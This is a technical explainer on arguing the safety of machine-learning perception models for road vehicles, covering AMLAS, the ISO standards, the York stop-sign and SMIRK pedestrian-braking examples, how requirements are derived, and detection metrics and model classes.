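# Choosing, Training and Testing Machine-Learning Perception Models for Road Vehicles: How Safety Is Justified

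## What a perception model does and how its safety is argued

A perception model is a machine-learning model trained to turn sensor data into a description of the scene around a vehicle, such as the location of a pedestrian. Driver-assistance functions such as automatic emergency braking use these models, and automated driving systems depend on them to locate other road users, signs and obstacles. The sensor is often a camera, sometimes combined with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses).

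Engineers justify the safety of such a function with a safety case, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe as evidence joined to a clear and defensible argument that a system is safe in a particular operating context. For a car, that context is largely the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the function is designed to work. Nobody specifies in advance how a perception model should treat every possible image, so the evidence has to come from how developers chose, trained and tested the model.

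### Two worked examples

Researchers at the University of York use a stop-sign detector for an automated car on UK roads to demonstrate AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), their method for building a safety case around a trained model. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, reworks the same example for BSI, the British standards body. The example does not describe an actual product, and the York paper's graph of performance in fog only illustrates what such a graph would look like. Hawkins leaves out hardware faults and some of the requirements in the guidance he applies. He also co-wrote the York paper, so agreement between the two documents does not independently confirm either.

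SMIRK, by contrast, is pedestrian emergency-braking software that anyone can download and run. The Swedish research institute RISE built it with several engineering firms, and Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, its data and a complete safety case for its trained component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They applied AMLAS without the York authors, which makes SMIRK the better test of whether outsiders can use the method. But SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, and its developers stress that it "shall never be used in a real vehicle". Its ODD is limited to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Arguing safety within this ODD still took 34 separate documents, data sets and other items.

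### From camera image to brakes

As York's car approaches a junction, its camera captures a frame, meaning one image. A full HD frame holds a little over six million numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Pre-processing software evens out the light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. In Hawkins's version, the software can also reject a frame that is too dark, too noisy or spoiled by dead pixels, and the rejection can trigger a safe-state mechanism elsewhere in the vehicle.

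Next, the detector outputs a bounding box for each object, a rectangle given by the coordinates of its corners, and a class label such as "stop sign". Both examples use detectors from the YOLO family, in which a single neural network produces boxes and labels in one pass. The results go into an object database, together with information from other channels. Software there tracks each object from frame to frame and estimates its position and trajectory. It also has to merge and discard entries because the database has limited space. Decision software then uses the database to command the brakes, accelerator and steering.

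A detector error becomes a hazard only through its effect on these later stages. Missing the stop sign in one frame has little effect, because the camera captures many more frames during the encounter (the whole approach to one object). But if the detector keeps missing the sign, no stop sign enters the database and the car drives into the junction at speed. The number of misses the car can tolerate depends on frame rate, speed and braking distance, and engineers use that number to set a numerical requirement on the model.

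False detections do harm too. A car that brakes for an advertising board risks being hit from behind. Detecting a real sign but misjudging its location can be just as bad. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a sign meant only for vehicles leaving a motorway, which could make a car on the main carriageway stop abruptly. A detector can also locate a sign correctly but confuse a 30 mph limit with a 60 mph one.

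SMIRK triggers braking differently. The radar first detects an object, and software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and object keep their present motion. If that time is below four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, an anomaly detector, itself a trained model, checks whether the image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Hand-written rules then check whether the detection is physically plausible, for example whether the pedestrian is on the ground. SMIRK brakes only if the combined confidence passes a threshold, and it always brakes at full power.

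These checks are meant to prevent "ghost braking", an emergency stop with no pedestrian in the way. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but noted that the driver can still brake in that case. The driver can do nothing about ghost braking, so braking at the slightest suspicion is not a safe default. However, each check is another point at which the system can discard a real pedestrian, and none can recover one that the detector missed.

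### How a model learns, and how engineers score it

Both detectors are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where x is an image and y is the correct answer, here the true boxes and labels. They assume that an unknown function f links images to correct answers, and they look for a function h that approximates f. Here h is a neural network with many adjustable numbers called weights; SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The aim is generalisation, meaning good outputs on images outside the training set, which a low loss on the training images does not guarantee.

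Testers start scoring the result by computing intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a stop sign's true box measures 60 by 60 pixels and the detector outputs a box of the same size 30 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 30 × 60 = 1,800 square pixels, the total area is 3,600 + 3,600 − 1,800 = 5,400, and the IoU is 0.33. With the common threshold of 0.5, testers count that box as wrong.

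That sign is now part of a test set of five images. Four show one stop sign each, and the fifth shows only an advertising board. The detector outputs one box per image, each with a confidence score. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that are detected. The table lists the boxes in order of confidence.

| Confidence | IoU | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
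|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | no sign | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Counting all five boxes, precision is 60% and recall is 75%. Ignoring boxes with a confidence under 0.5 raises precision to 75% and leaves recall unchanged, though on most data a higher threshold misses some real objects. Average precision summarises all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here recall rises in three steps of 0.25, at precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75, so the area is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for all object classes. If the same detector scores 0.91 on speed-limit signs, its mAP over the two classes is 0.80, which does not show that it performs worse on stop signs.

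None of these numbers measures safety directly. The car might well have stopped correctly even with the misplaced box in the table. Borg and colleagues describe a real case in which SMIRK's detector found the pedestrian but scored an IoU of only 0.3, probably because a single pixel below the visible arm had stretched the true box. Braking would still have been right if the pedestrian was on a collision course. Recall also depends on how misses are counted, so two recall figures can't be compared without knowing the rule behind each. SMIRK's testers record a miss only when an image contains a pedestrian and the detector outputs no box at all. Under that rule, the third box in the table is a false detection but no sign counts as missed, so recall rises from 75% to 100% on the same outputs.

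### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

Conventional safety-related software starts from a written specification, and engineers can review and test the code against it line by line. Perception models use machine learning because nobody can write a rule for which patterns of pixels are pedestrians. Example data take the place of the specification. If the data contain no children or no heavy rain, the specification is in effect incomplete, and a code review will not reveal what is missing.

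Inspecting the finished model does not help much either. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) points out that most trained models are too opaque for an engineer to tell whether they meet a safety requirement. The paper's own case is a model that estimates battery charge, where a simple conventional monitor can intervene based on voltage and temperature. Pedestrian detection is harder to monitor because no equally simple measurement shows that the model has missed someone.

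A perception model can also fail when nothing has broken. If it misses a pedestrian in low sun, it may still be running exactly as its developers built it, on working hardware and without bugs. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning a shortfall in what the system can do, as distinct from a fault such as a short circuit in a brake controller.

### The standards

The main standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divide the work along that line. ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018), adapted from a general industrial standard, covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, including both hardware and software. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functional insufficiencies in the specification or in the performance of a component. Engineers usually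 call it SOTIF. It excludes cybersecurity and the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 were not written mainly for trained models. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, tailors and extends both for the AI elements of a vehicle. It has no checklist with pass marks. ISO states in the introduction that detailed requirements are not possible, given the range of applications and the pace of change, so the document concentrates on helping each project build its own assurance argument. The older standards still apply alongside it. Skoglund and colleagues explain that a conventional pre-processing component falls under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system, and that a function with complex sensors such as cameras needs all three documents.

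ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers design, testing and activities after deployment for whole driving systems at automation levels 3 and 4, where the system drives within its ODD. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. SMIRK is level 1 driver assistance, so it is outside the scope of ISO/TS 5083. All these ISO documents are voluntary; UN and national rules determine whether a vehicle may go on sale.

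ISO is developing a successor to ISO/PAS 8800. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements, which later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. Both joined ISO's work programme on 7 October 2026 as planned International Standards. In June, ISO had also begun a technical report on applying the 2024 specification to automotive use cases. Teams starting now still have to work from the 2024 text and can expect some of its vocabulary to change.

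### The six stages of AMLAS

ISO's documents leave open how a team should collect its evidence and join it into an argument. AMLAS is one answer. It is a method and not a standard, and it mainly addresses models that developers train by supervised learning before release. Paterson and colleagues set out six stages:

1. Safety assurance scoping. Engineers describe the component, the system around it and its operating environment, and decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements fall on it. At this point the requirements do not mention machine learning.
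2. Requirements assurance. They translate those requirements into terms that suit a trained model, covering both its performance and its robustness to changes such as rain, fog or glare.
3. Data management. They specify and gather three separate sets: development data for training and tuning, internal test data for comparing versions, and verification data, which the developers do not get to use.
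4. Model learning. Developers train candidate models, each a version with fixed weights, and select one with the help of the internal test data.
5. Model verification. Independent testers try the selected model on the verification data, with mathematical proof as a supplement where it is feasible.
6. Model deployment. Engineers integrate the model into the vehicle system and check that the original safety requirements still hold there.

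Each stage produces part of the safety case, and results from one stage can require changes to earlier ones. For example, if verification reveals a weakness in fog, the team may have to revise the robustness requirement, gather more foggy images and retrain the model.

### Two meanings of "validation"

Machine-learning engineers and safety engineers use the word "validation" differently. In machine learning, validation data are a part of the development data that developers use to tune the model. SMIRK's team trained on about 80% of its development data and used the rest to set the confidence score above which a detection counts as a pedestrian. In safety engineering, validation means checking that a requirement or a finished system is right for its purpose in the world. In the SOTIF process, this includes searching for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed yet.

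Borg and colleagues need both senses of "validation" in one paper. Confusing the two is especially dangerous when a developer reports that a model "passed validation" and means only that it scored well on the data used to tune it. An assessor, the independent person who judges the safety case, could easily take this as evidence of a safety test that never took place.

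## Turning a vehicle hazard into a requirement the model can be tested against

York derives its stop-sign requirements by starting with the vehicle and considering machine learning only at the end. The hazard is a car that drives past a stop sign because the detector missed it. Engineers first decide how many missed signs they can accept per 1,000 miles of driving, and Paterson and colleagues suggest a careful and competent human driver as the benchmark. They then divide the acceptable number of misses by the number of stop signs along 1,000 miles of road to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.

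Neither York document gives numbers for this step, so the ones here are invented. If the analysis allows 0.01 missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and the car passes 20 stop signs in that distance, the acceptable probability of missing a given sign is 0.01 / 20 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

The engineers then work out how far away the car must detect the sign to stop without harsh braking. A car travelling at speed v, with a response delay t and a deceleration a, needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a comfortable deceleration of 3.5 m/s², that is 10 + 57 = 67 m. At 60 mph it is 116 m. York uses 80 m but does not state the speed or braking performance behind it. On these assumptions, 80 m is enough for the slower car but 36 m too short for the faster one, so an assessor would have to ask for the missing figures, including braking performance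 on a wet road.

The derivation produces three safety requirements on the detector:

- **SR1, missed signs.** It must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 m.
- **SR2, false detections.** Where there is no stop sign on the planned path, the probability of detecting one must be below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3, position.** It must place a stop sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

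This wording of SR2 comes from Paterson and colleagues. In Hawkins's version, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means that it must correctly report no sign more than 99% of the time. But a tester could also read this as banning false detections only if they occur in more than 99% of frames, so a detector that reported nonexistent stop signs in 98% of frames would pass. A tester might also take the 99% to be the detector's own confidence score. Teams would do better to use the Paterson wording.

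Even in that wording, SR2 is a loose limit. At ten frames a second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 frames, so the limit allows the detector to report 360 stop signs that do not exist. The requirement makes sense only if later software discards most of them, which means the safety case depends on that software too. The software could wait for several detections in a row or, as Hawkins suggests, use GPS to estimate how likely a stop sign is at that location.

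### Three requirements become one score

Developers can't score a detector directly against SR3, because the detector outputs boxes in pixels, not positions in metres. York therefore translates all three requirements into a single machine-learning requirement, MLR1, which sets a minimum mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90 for stop signs. The reasoning is that mAP reflects recall, precision and, through the IoU threshold, location.

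Under a further requirement, MLR2, the detector must also reach this score in difficult conditions. The tests vary rain and fog (each none, low, medium or high), glare (none, or at an angle of 0, 30 or 60) and the surroundings (normal, bright or dark). The sign may also be 10% or 50% obscured, and its damage may be minor or severe.

The translation fails because a detector can meet MLR1 without meeting SR1. For example, a detector might never report a false sign but find only 90% of the real ones, however low its confidence threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, and the rest of the curve adds nothing, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. This meets MLR1 but falls short of the 95% in SR1. The choice of formula also changes the score slightly. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) notes that some benchmarks average the precision at eleven fixed recall values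 instead of measuring the whole area under the curve. This detector would then score 10/11, or 0.91.

Meeting MLR1 does not ensure that SR2 is met either, because precision depends on how many sign-free images the test set contains. Suppose a detector finds 95% of signs and has a false detection in 1% of sign-free frames. On 1,000 frames with a sign and 1,000 without, it makes 950 correct detections and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. But with 20 signs per 1,000 miles, only about one frame in 1,000 shows a sign within 80 m. At that ratio, the same detector makes nearly 10,000 false detections for its 950 correct ones, and its precision is about 9%. In both cases the detector is exactly at the SR2 limit.

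Position is harder still. To justify the 0.90, both York documents propose calculating distances from video images and showing that a box with an IoU too low for MLR1 also violates the 1.2 m limit. Safety requires the converse, that any box violating the 1.2 m limit also counts as wrong in the mAP calculation, which does not follow from what they propose to show.

Suppose a sign 0.8 m wide is 80 m away and covers 10 by 10 pixels. A box placed 1.2 m to one side would not overlap the sign, so it would fail. But if the detector draws a box of 11 by 11 pixels around the sign, the IoU is 100/121, or 0.83, which passes easily. Software that estimates distance from the size of the box would then put the sign at 73 m, which is 7 m too close. A car that takes distance from lidar or a map would avoid this error, but then the evidence for SR3 has to come from those sources and not from mAP.

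Paterson and colleagues write that a single value is rarely enough to define a safe performance threshold. The straightforward fix is to set separate limits for recall, false detections per sign-free frame and position error. All three should be measured at the confidence threshold the car will use, because an average over all possible thresholds doesn't describe how the installed detector will perform.

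They also name two common ways to check that machine-learning requirements preserve the original safety requirements: review by domain experts, and simulation of a system that meets the new requirements. Simulation is a stricter test if the team gives the simulated car the worst detector the requirements allow, such as the one with 90% recall, instead of a typical one.

MLR2 needs tightening as well. Its six features give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and it does not specify clearly whether the detector must reach 0.90 in each of them or only on average. A detector that scored 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.73 at the four fog levels would average 0.90 despite performing poorly in thick fog. MLR2 also does not define "high" fog in metres of visibility, so two testers could choose very different images and both claim to have followed the requirement.

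### From frames to encounters

York sets its tolerance for missed signs by sign, then writes SR1 by frame. At 20 m/s, a car covers the last 80 m to a sign in four seconds, and its camera captures 40 frames at ten frames a second, or more if the car slows down. Over 40 frames, a 95% detection rate allows an average of two missed frames per sign.

Over 20 signs there are 800 frames and 40 permitted misses, and their effect depends on where they fall:

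| Pattern of misses over 20 signs | Frames detected | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Two scattered misses on every sign | 95% | Tracking software bridges the gaps and the car stops every time |
| The first six frames of six signs | 95.5% | The car detects six signs late and has to brake harder |
| All 40 frames of one sign | 95% | The car never detects that sign and drives past it |

The middle row follows from the stopping distance. If the car needs 67 m to stop comfortably, it has only the first 13 m of the 80 m to detect the sign, which is about six frames. Later detections still help, but the car then has to brake harder.

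The last row is the dangerous one. The sign may be faded or half covered by a branch, and whatever hides it in one frame also hides it in the next. Missing one sign in 20 is a hundred times the rate of one in 2,000 that the invented budget allowed. We can't rule this pattern out by multiplying 5% by itself for each frame, because consecutive frames look alike and misses tend to come in runs.

As Paterson and colleagues explain, the method lets engineers specify how many detections per sign the decision software needs to respond safely, but SR1 omits that number. A requirement written per encounter would include it. For instance, it could require at least three detections before the car is within 67 m of the sign, in at least 1,999 of 2,000 approaches. Showing that a detector meets such a requirement takes far more test encounters than counting frames does, which may be one reason teams prefer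 to count frames.

False detections have the same problem. If they occur in one percent of frames, they could be isolated errors that tracking software discards, or they could all come from a single advertising board that the detector misclassifies as a stop sign on every approach.

### SMIRK's requirements and where its numbers came from

SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into two requirements for the pedestrian recognition component. It must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar gives a time to collision below four seconds, and it must reject false detections caused by input that does not resemble the training data.

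The team took the four seconds from the earlier emergency-braking design on which it modelled SMIRK, and checked the value against braking distances at different speeds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 m in four seconds, which fits the 80 m used in most of the detailed requirements.

The team adapted these requirements from a set that Gauerhof and colleagues wrote in 2020 for pedestrian detection at crossings, and added two limits inspired by 2019 work by Henriksson and colleagues. All of them apply to pedestrians on or close to the road.

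| Measure | Limit | Distance | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians | at least 93% | 80 m | Example value in the AMLAS guidance |
| False negative rate | at most 7% | 50 m | Henriksson and colleagues |
| False positives per image | at most 0.1% | 80 m | Henriksson and colleagues |
| Sequences of five frames with more than one miss | at most 1% | 80 m | Gauerhof and colleagues |
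| Position error | at most 50 cm | 80 m | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Processing speed | at least 10 frames a second | any | Gauerhof and colleagues |

The team justifies the processing speed by noting that faster processing would hardly shorten the total braking distance. The 93% accuracy requirement has a weaker basis. It began as an example in a guidance document, and the team then confirmed it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. Those checks support the figure as workable for SMIRK in its simulator, but they do not show that missing about 7% of pedestrians is acceptable. No calculation connects the figure to a tolerable number of collisions. When the team turned the requirement to identify pedestrians in "all valid scenarios" into one for 93% accuracy, it accepted a risk without stating how large it was.

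"Accuracy" is also an awkward measure for a detector because the usual formula counts true negatives, meaning correct reports that nothing is there. Borg and colleagues point out that object detection has none, so they limit false positives per image instead of a false positive rate. The 93% needs an equally careful definition, or two testers could calculate it differently.

SMIRK's requirement for sequences of frames improves on York's. At least 99% of five-frame sequences, which last half a second at ten frames a second, must contain no more than one miss. This rules out frequent short gaps in detection. But a pedestrian who is never detected produces only failing sequences, so if all encounters are equally long, one pedestrian in 100 could go undetected for the whole approach without breaking the limit.

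The robustness requirements contain no percentages. Within 50 m, the component must perform as required in every situation in the ODD, and it must identify pedestrians of any size or appearance in any upright pose. "Upright" is a significant restriction, because the developers did not design SMIRK to detect someone sitting or lying on the road.

The requirements on size and appearance came from a formal inspection, the expert-review route that Paterson and colleagues describe. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the specification separately, each from an assigned perspective, and then met to compare findings. Because they had worked separately, the team could use the overlap between their lists to estimate how much work remained. The inspection was good at finding missing requirements, but the reviewers had less basis for judging whether 93% was the right number, because there was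 no risk calculation to inspect.

### Metrics that weigh errors by their danger

One problem with mAP is that it gives equal weight to errors with very different consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane with missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. Both misses lower recall by the same amount.

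The paper proposes scoring errors by the braking they would cause. For a missed object, the metric is the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment while the detector was missing it. If the object is stationary at distance R, the required deceleration is v² / (2(R − vt)), which is the stopping-distance formula rearranged. With the speed v of 20 m/s and delay t of half a second used earlier, an object missed until it is 67 m away requires 3.5 m/s². At 40 m the requirement is 6.7 m/s², and at 30 m it is 10 m/s², which the paper takes as the limit of emergency braking. For a phantom object, the metric is the total speed the car would lose by braking for it.

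Each metric gives one score for the whole track of an object. For a missed object, the score reflects only the worst moment, however long the miss lasted. For a phantom, the speed loss adds up over time, so the metric distinguishes a brief error from a lasting one. In one recording, a phantom stayed about 20 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. It never required more than gentle braking, but the unnecessary speed loss added up to 26 km/h.

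Kaul and colleagues applied the metrics to three detection systems on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for critical errors. The remaining errors are not necessarily real dangers, because the filter for possible collisions ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were not in the test car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the metrics to find failures worth examining, not to certify safety.

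*EPSM* rates the safety of object and lane detection with a single score between 0 and 1. For objects, Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply how soon a collision could happen by how badly it would injure someone, and give the worst error 16 times the normal weight. In one example, the detector keeps missing a car that approaches a junction from the left and hits the test vehicle. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04.

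The example shows the weakness of F1 well, but the safety score falls because its designers built it to fall in such cases. They also used an artificial sensor model instead of trained detectors, and did not test whether better scores go with fewer crashes. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), first published in 2020, has a similar limitation. It reports one result with an mAP of 0.22 and a safety score of 0.58, and another with an mAP of 0.37 and a safety score of 0.47. The two metrics rank these results in opposite order, and only driving outcomes could show which result is better.

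Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, tested their metric against collisions in simulation. Under this metric, a predicted box should cover the whole object as seen from the car and should not place it farther away than it is. Placing an object slightly too close makes the car cautious, while placing it too far away can cause a crash. They connected several detectors to an automatic emergency-braking function and compared each detector's scores with the simulated car's collision rate. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) builds the same asymmetry between too close and too far into average precision.

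The correlation with collisions was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for the nuScenes Detection Score (a standard benchmark measure that also counts errors in position, size, orientation and speed), and 0.93 for a combination of that score and the new metric. This is the most direct evidence that a safety-weighted metric can predict driving outcomes better than mAP, but it comes from one braking function, a small set of detectors and the team that designed the metric. Nearly half of the improvement over mAP came from the standard nuScenes score alone.

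In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the same group also changed the training loss of SparseDrive, a model that learns perception and route planning together, to put more weight on the side of each object nearest the car. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while the standard detection score dropped slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. A team choosing between the two versions by the standard score would have picked the one with more collisions. However, the experiment compared planned paths with recorded traffic, which could not react to the car.

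That limitation matters because results on recorded data do not always carry over to driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares route-planning methods' scores on recorded data with their scores in interactive simulation, where the car's actions change what happens next. The overall scores agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation for the collision measure alone was only 0.45. With just eight methods, 0.45 could easily be due to chance, and the simulation score does not measure safety alone, since it also penalises slow driving. Still, a low collision rate on recorded data is weak evidence of how a car will behave when driving.

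None of these metrics comes with a justified pass mark. A team that replaced "mAP at least 0.90" with a safety score of at least 0.90 would still have to justify the 0.90. Braking demand is the easiest to connect to a vehicle requirement because it is measured in physical units. If engineers decide that the car should never need to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² to stop at a sign, then at 20 m/s it must recognise the sign from at least 67 m away, and testers can check every approach against that distance.

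## Choosing a class of model and justifying the choice

Before training, developers choose the kind of model they will use (the model class). According to Hawkins's summary, ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to justify that the selected AI technologies and methods "are capable of fulfilling the AI safety requirements". The document does not rank the options, and ISO states in the scope that it does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, so a team can't justify a detector by pointing to a list of approved types.

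AMLAS has a matching claim that the type of model selected is appropriate for meeting the machine-learning safety requirements. The evidence is the model development log, where developers record each decision and their reasons. Paterson and colleagues accept that factors other than safety will influence the choice, but the team must show that these factors do not stop the model from meeting its safety requirements.

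The choice of model class should depend mainly on limits that more training data cannot remove. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, distinguish weaknesses built into a network's design from those caused by its data or training, which developers can often repair later. Poor detection in fog can be a data problem. In *FogDrive* (2026), a test on synthetic driving scenes, detectors trained on foggy images recovered essentially all the performance that a detector trained on clear images lost in fog. Using software to remove the fog from the image before detection recovered at most half of the loss. By contrast, a single camera does not measure distance, and extra training data will not change that.

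In York's general guidance, *Sufficiency of the learning process*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson call for a model that performs well, handles unfamiliar inputs, can be reused and produces output that people can analyse, all within the available time and computing power. A team choosing a perception model also needs to know whether its confidence scores are trustworthy and whether any properties of the network can be proved mathematically.

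### Detecting objects in a single image

York and SMIRK both use YOLO, a one-stage (single-pass) detector. Borg and colleagues describe YOLO as having three parts. The backbone extracts features, which are numbers that respond to visual patterns such as edges. The neck combines features at several scales so the detector can handle objects of different sizes. The head produces the bounding boxes and class probabilities. YOLO divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts boxes with confidence scores.

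Several cells often respond to the same pedestrian. A final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box and deletes any other box that overlaps it too much. This can delete the box around a second, real person. Suppose an adult's box measures 40 by 100 pixels, and the box of a child standing in front measures 30 by 70 pixels and lies entirely inside it. Their IoU is 2,100/4,000, or 0.53. If the adult's box has the higher confidence and the software deletes overlaps above 0.5, it deletes the child's box. The car would still brake for the adult, but it would have no record of the child if the two then walked apart. SMIRK avoids this problem only because its ODD never contains more than one pedestrian.

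Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each region and refine its box. *Benchmarking ResNet Backbones in RT-DETR* (2026) describes them as more accurate but computationally demanding. The extra stage also helps engineers diagnose why a pedestrian was missed, because they can check whether the detector never proposed the region around the pedestrian or proposed it and then rejected it. Both York documents describe their detector conceptually as two functions, one that finds boxes and one that labels them. However, York chose YOLO, which does both at once, so a safety argument that assigned misses to one function and wrong labels to the other would not match the network.

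Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR, use attention, which computes how much each part of the image should influence every other part. The detector has a fixed number of slots, and each slot outputs either one box or "no object". Training matches every real object to exactly one slot, which discourages duplicate boxes and removes the need for non-maximum suppression.

The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of image parts, so the original DETR worked on a coarse version of the image and detected small objects poorly. In *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025), one DETR model had an mAP of 61% on large objects and 21% on small ones. RT-DETR, a later design for real-time use, reduces the computation by combining attention with convolutional layers, which YOLO also uses.

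Early braking depends on detecting objects while they are far away and look small in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a plausible value for a full HD camera, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall appears 21 pixels tall at 80 m. Most detectors' published scores are measured on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs that classes objects as small if their area is below 32 × 32 pixels, as this pedestrian's would be. A team that must detect pedestrians at 80 m should therefore look at the small-object score before the overall score.

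### Speed, accuracy and weather

Two comparisons from 2026 rank YOLO and RT-DETR in opposite order. Both use mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which is stricter than mAP at 0.5 alone.

| Source and test | YOLOv5, large version | RT-DETR, large version |
|---|---|---|
| *Le-DETR* (2026), COCO photographs | 49.0% at 5.6 ms per image | 53.4% at 5.5 ms (version 2) |
| *Real-Time Traffic Density Estimation* (2026), traffic benchmark | 52.4% at 56 frames a second | Less accurate than mid-sized YOLO models, at 30 frames a second |

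The two results come from different versions of RT-DETR, test conditions and speeds, so neither refutes the other. Together they show that a justification cannot safely assume that transformers are more accurate at the same speed. Part of the gap on COCO is also due to YOLOv5's age. The newer YOLOv8, in its medium size, scores 50.3% at 4.1 ms, against 51.9% at 4.5 ms for the medium RT-DETR. On small objects the two are only 1.2 points apart.

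A team has to measure a detector's slowest frames on its own hardware, as well as its average speed, because in a car a late detection can be as harmful as a missed one. In the traffic benchmark, the YOLO models had steadier timing than RT-DETR. In theory RT-DETR should have been steadier, because it does without non-maximum suppression, which takes longer when there are more boxes to compare. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) reports that a recent version, YOLO26, has also dropped this step, partly to reduce variation in timing, so the step no longer clearly separates the two classes. According to the paper, transformer detectors are also less suitable for hardware that relies on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

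Tests on general photographs leave out much of what makes driving difficult. *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that many well-known results come from general datasets, while a car's detector needs to work reliably at night, in rain and on distant or half-hidden road users.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) covers all three detector types. It compares results on clear-weather driving images from the BDD100K dataset with results in fog, rain, snow and darkness from the ACDC dataset. Pedestrian localisation scores were between 0.46 and 0.58 in fog and snow, and between 0.31 and 0.42 in rain and at night. For buses, the score fell from 0.66 in fog to 0.07 at night. The two datasets differ in roads and cameras as well as weather, but the fog and night results both come from ACDC. A difference of a few points between two detectors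 on COCO is small compared with the gap between fog and night. If the ODD includes night driving, daylight results are a poor basis for choosing between classes of model.

### Calibrated confidence

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a score of 0.8, which should be correct about 80% of the time. To measure this, testers sort the detections into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct detections. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

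D-ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |precision_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a pedestrian detector outputs 200 boxes:

| Confidence | Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Below 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The D-ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.075. The detector is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the lowest.

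Calibration matters when later software uses the score as a probability, for example to weigh a camera detection against a radar echo. It matters less if the software only compares the score with a fixed threshold that developers tuned on data. D-ECE is calculated only from the boxes that the detector outputs, so a detector could miss half of all pedestrians and still have a D-ECE of zero.

Poor calibration should rarely rule out a model class on its own, because calibration is one of the easier properties to repair. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) reviews the main methods and cites evidence that correcting scores after training can work better than training for calibration. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, converts each score to log-odds, divides by a constant T and converts back. With T = 1.34, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.90. The ranking of the detected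 boxes stays the same, and the correction does not recover missed pedestrians.

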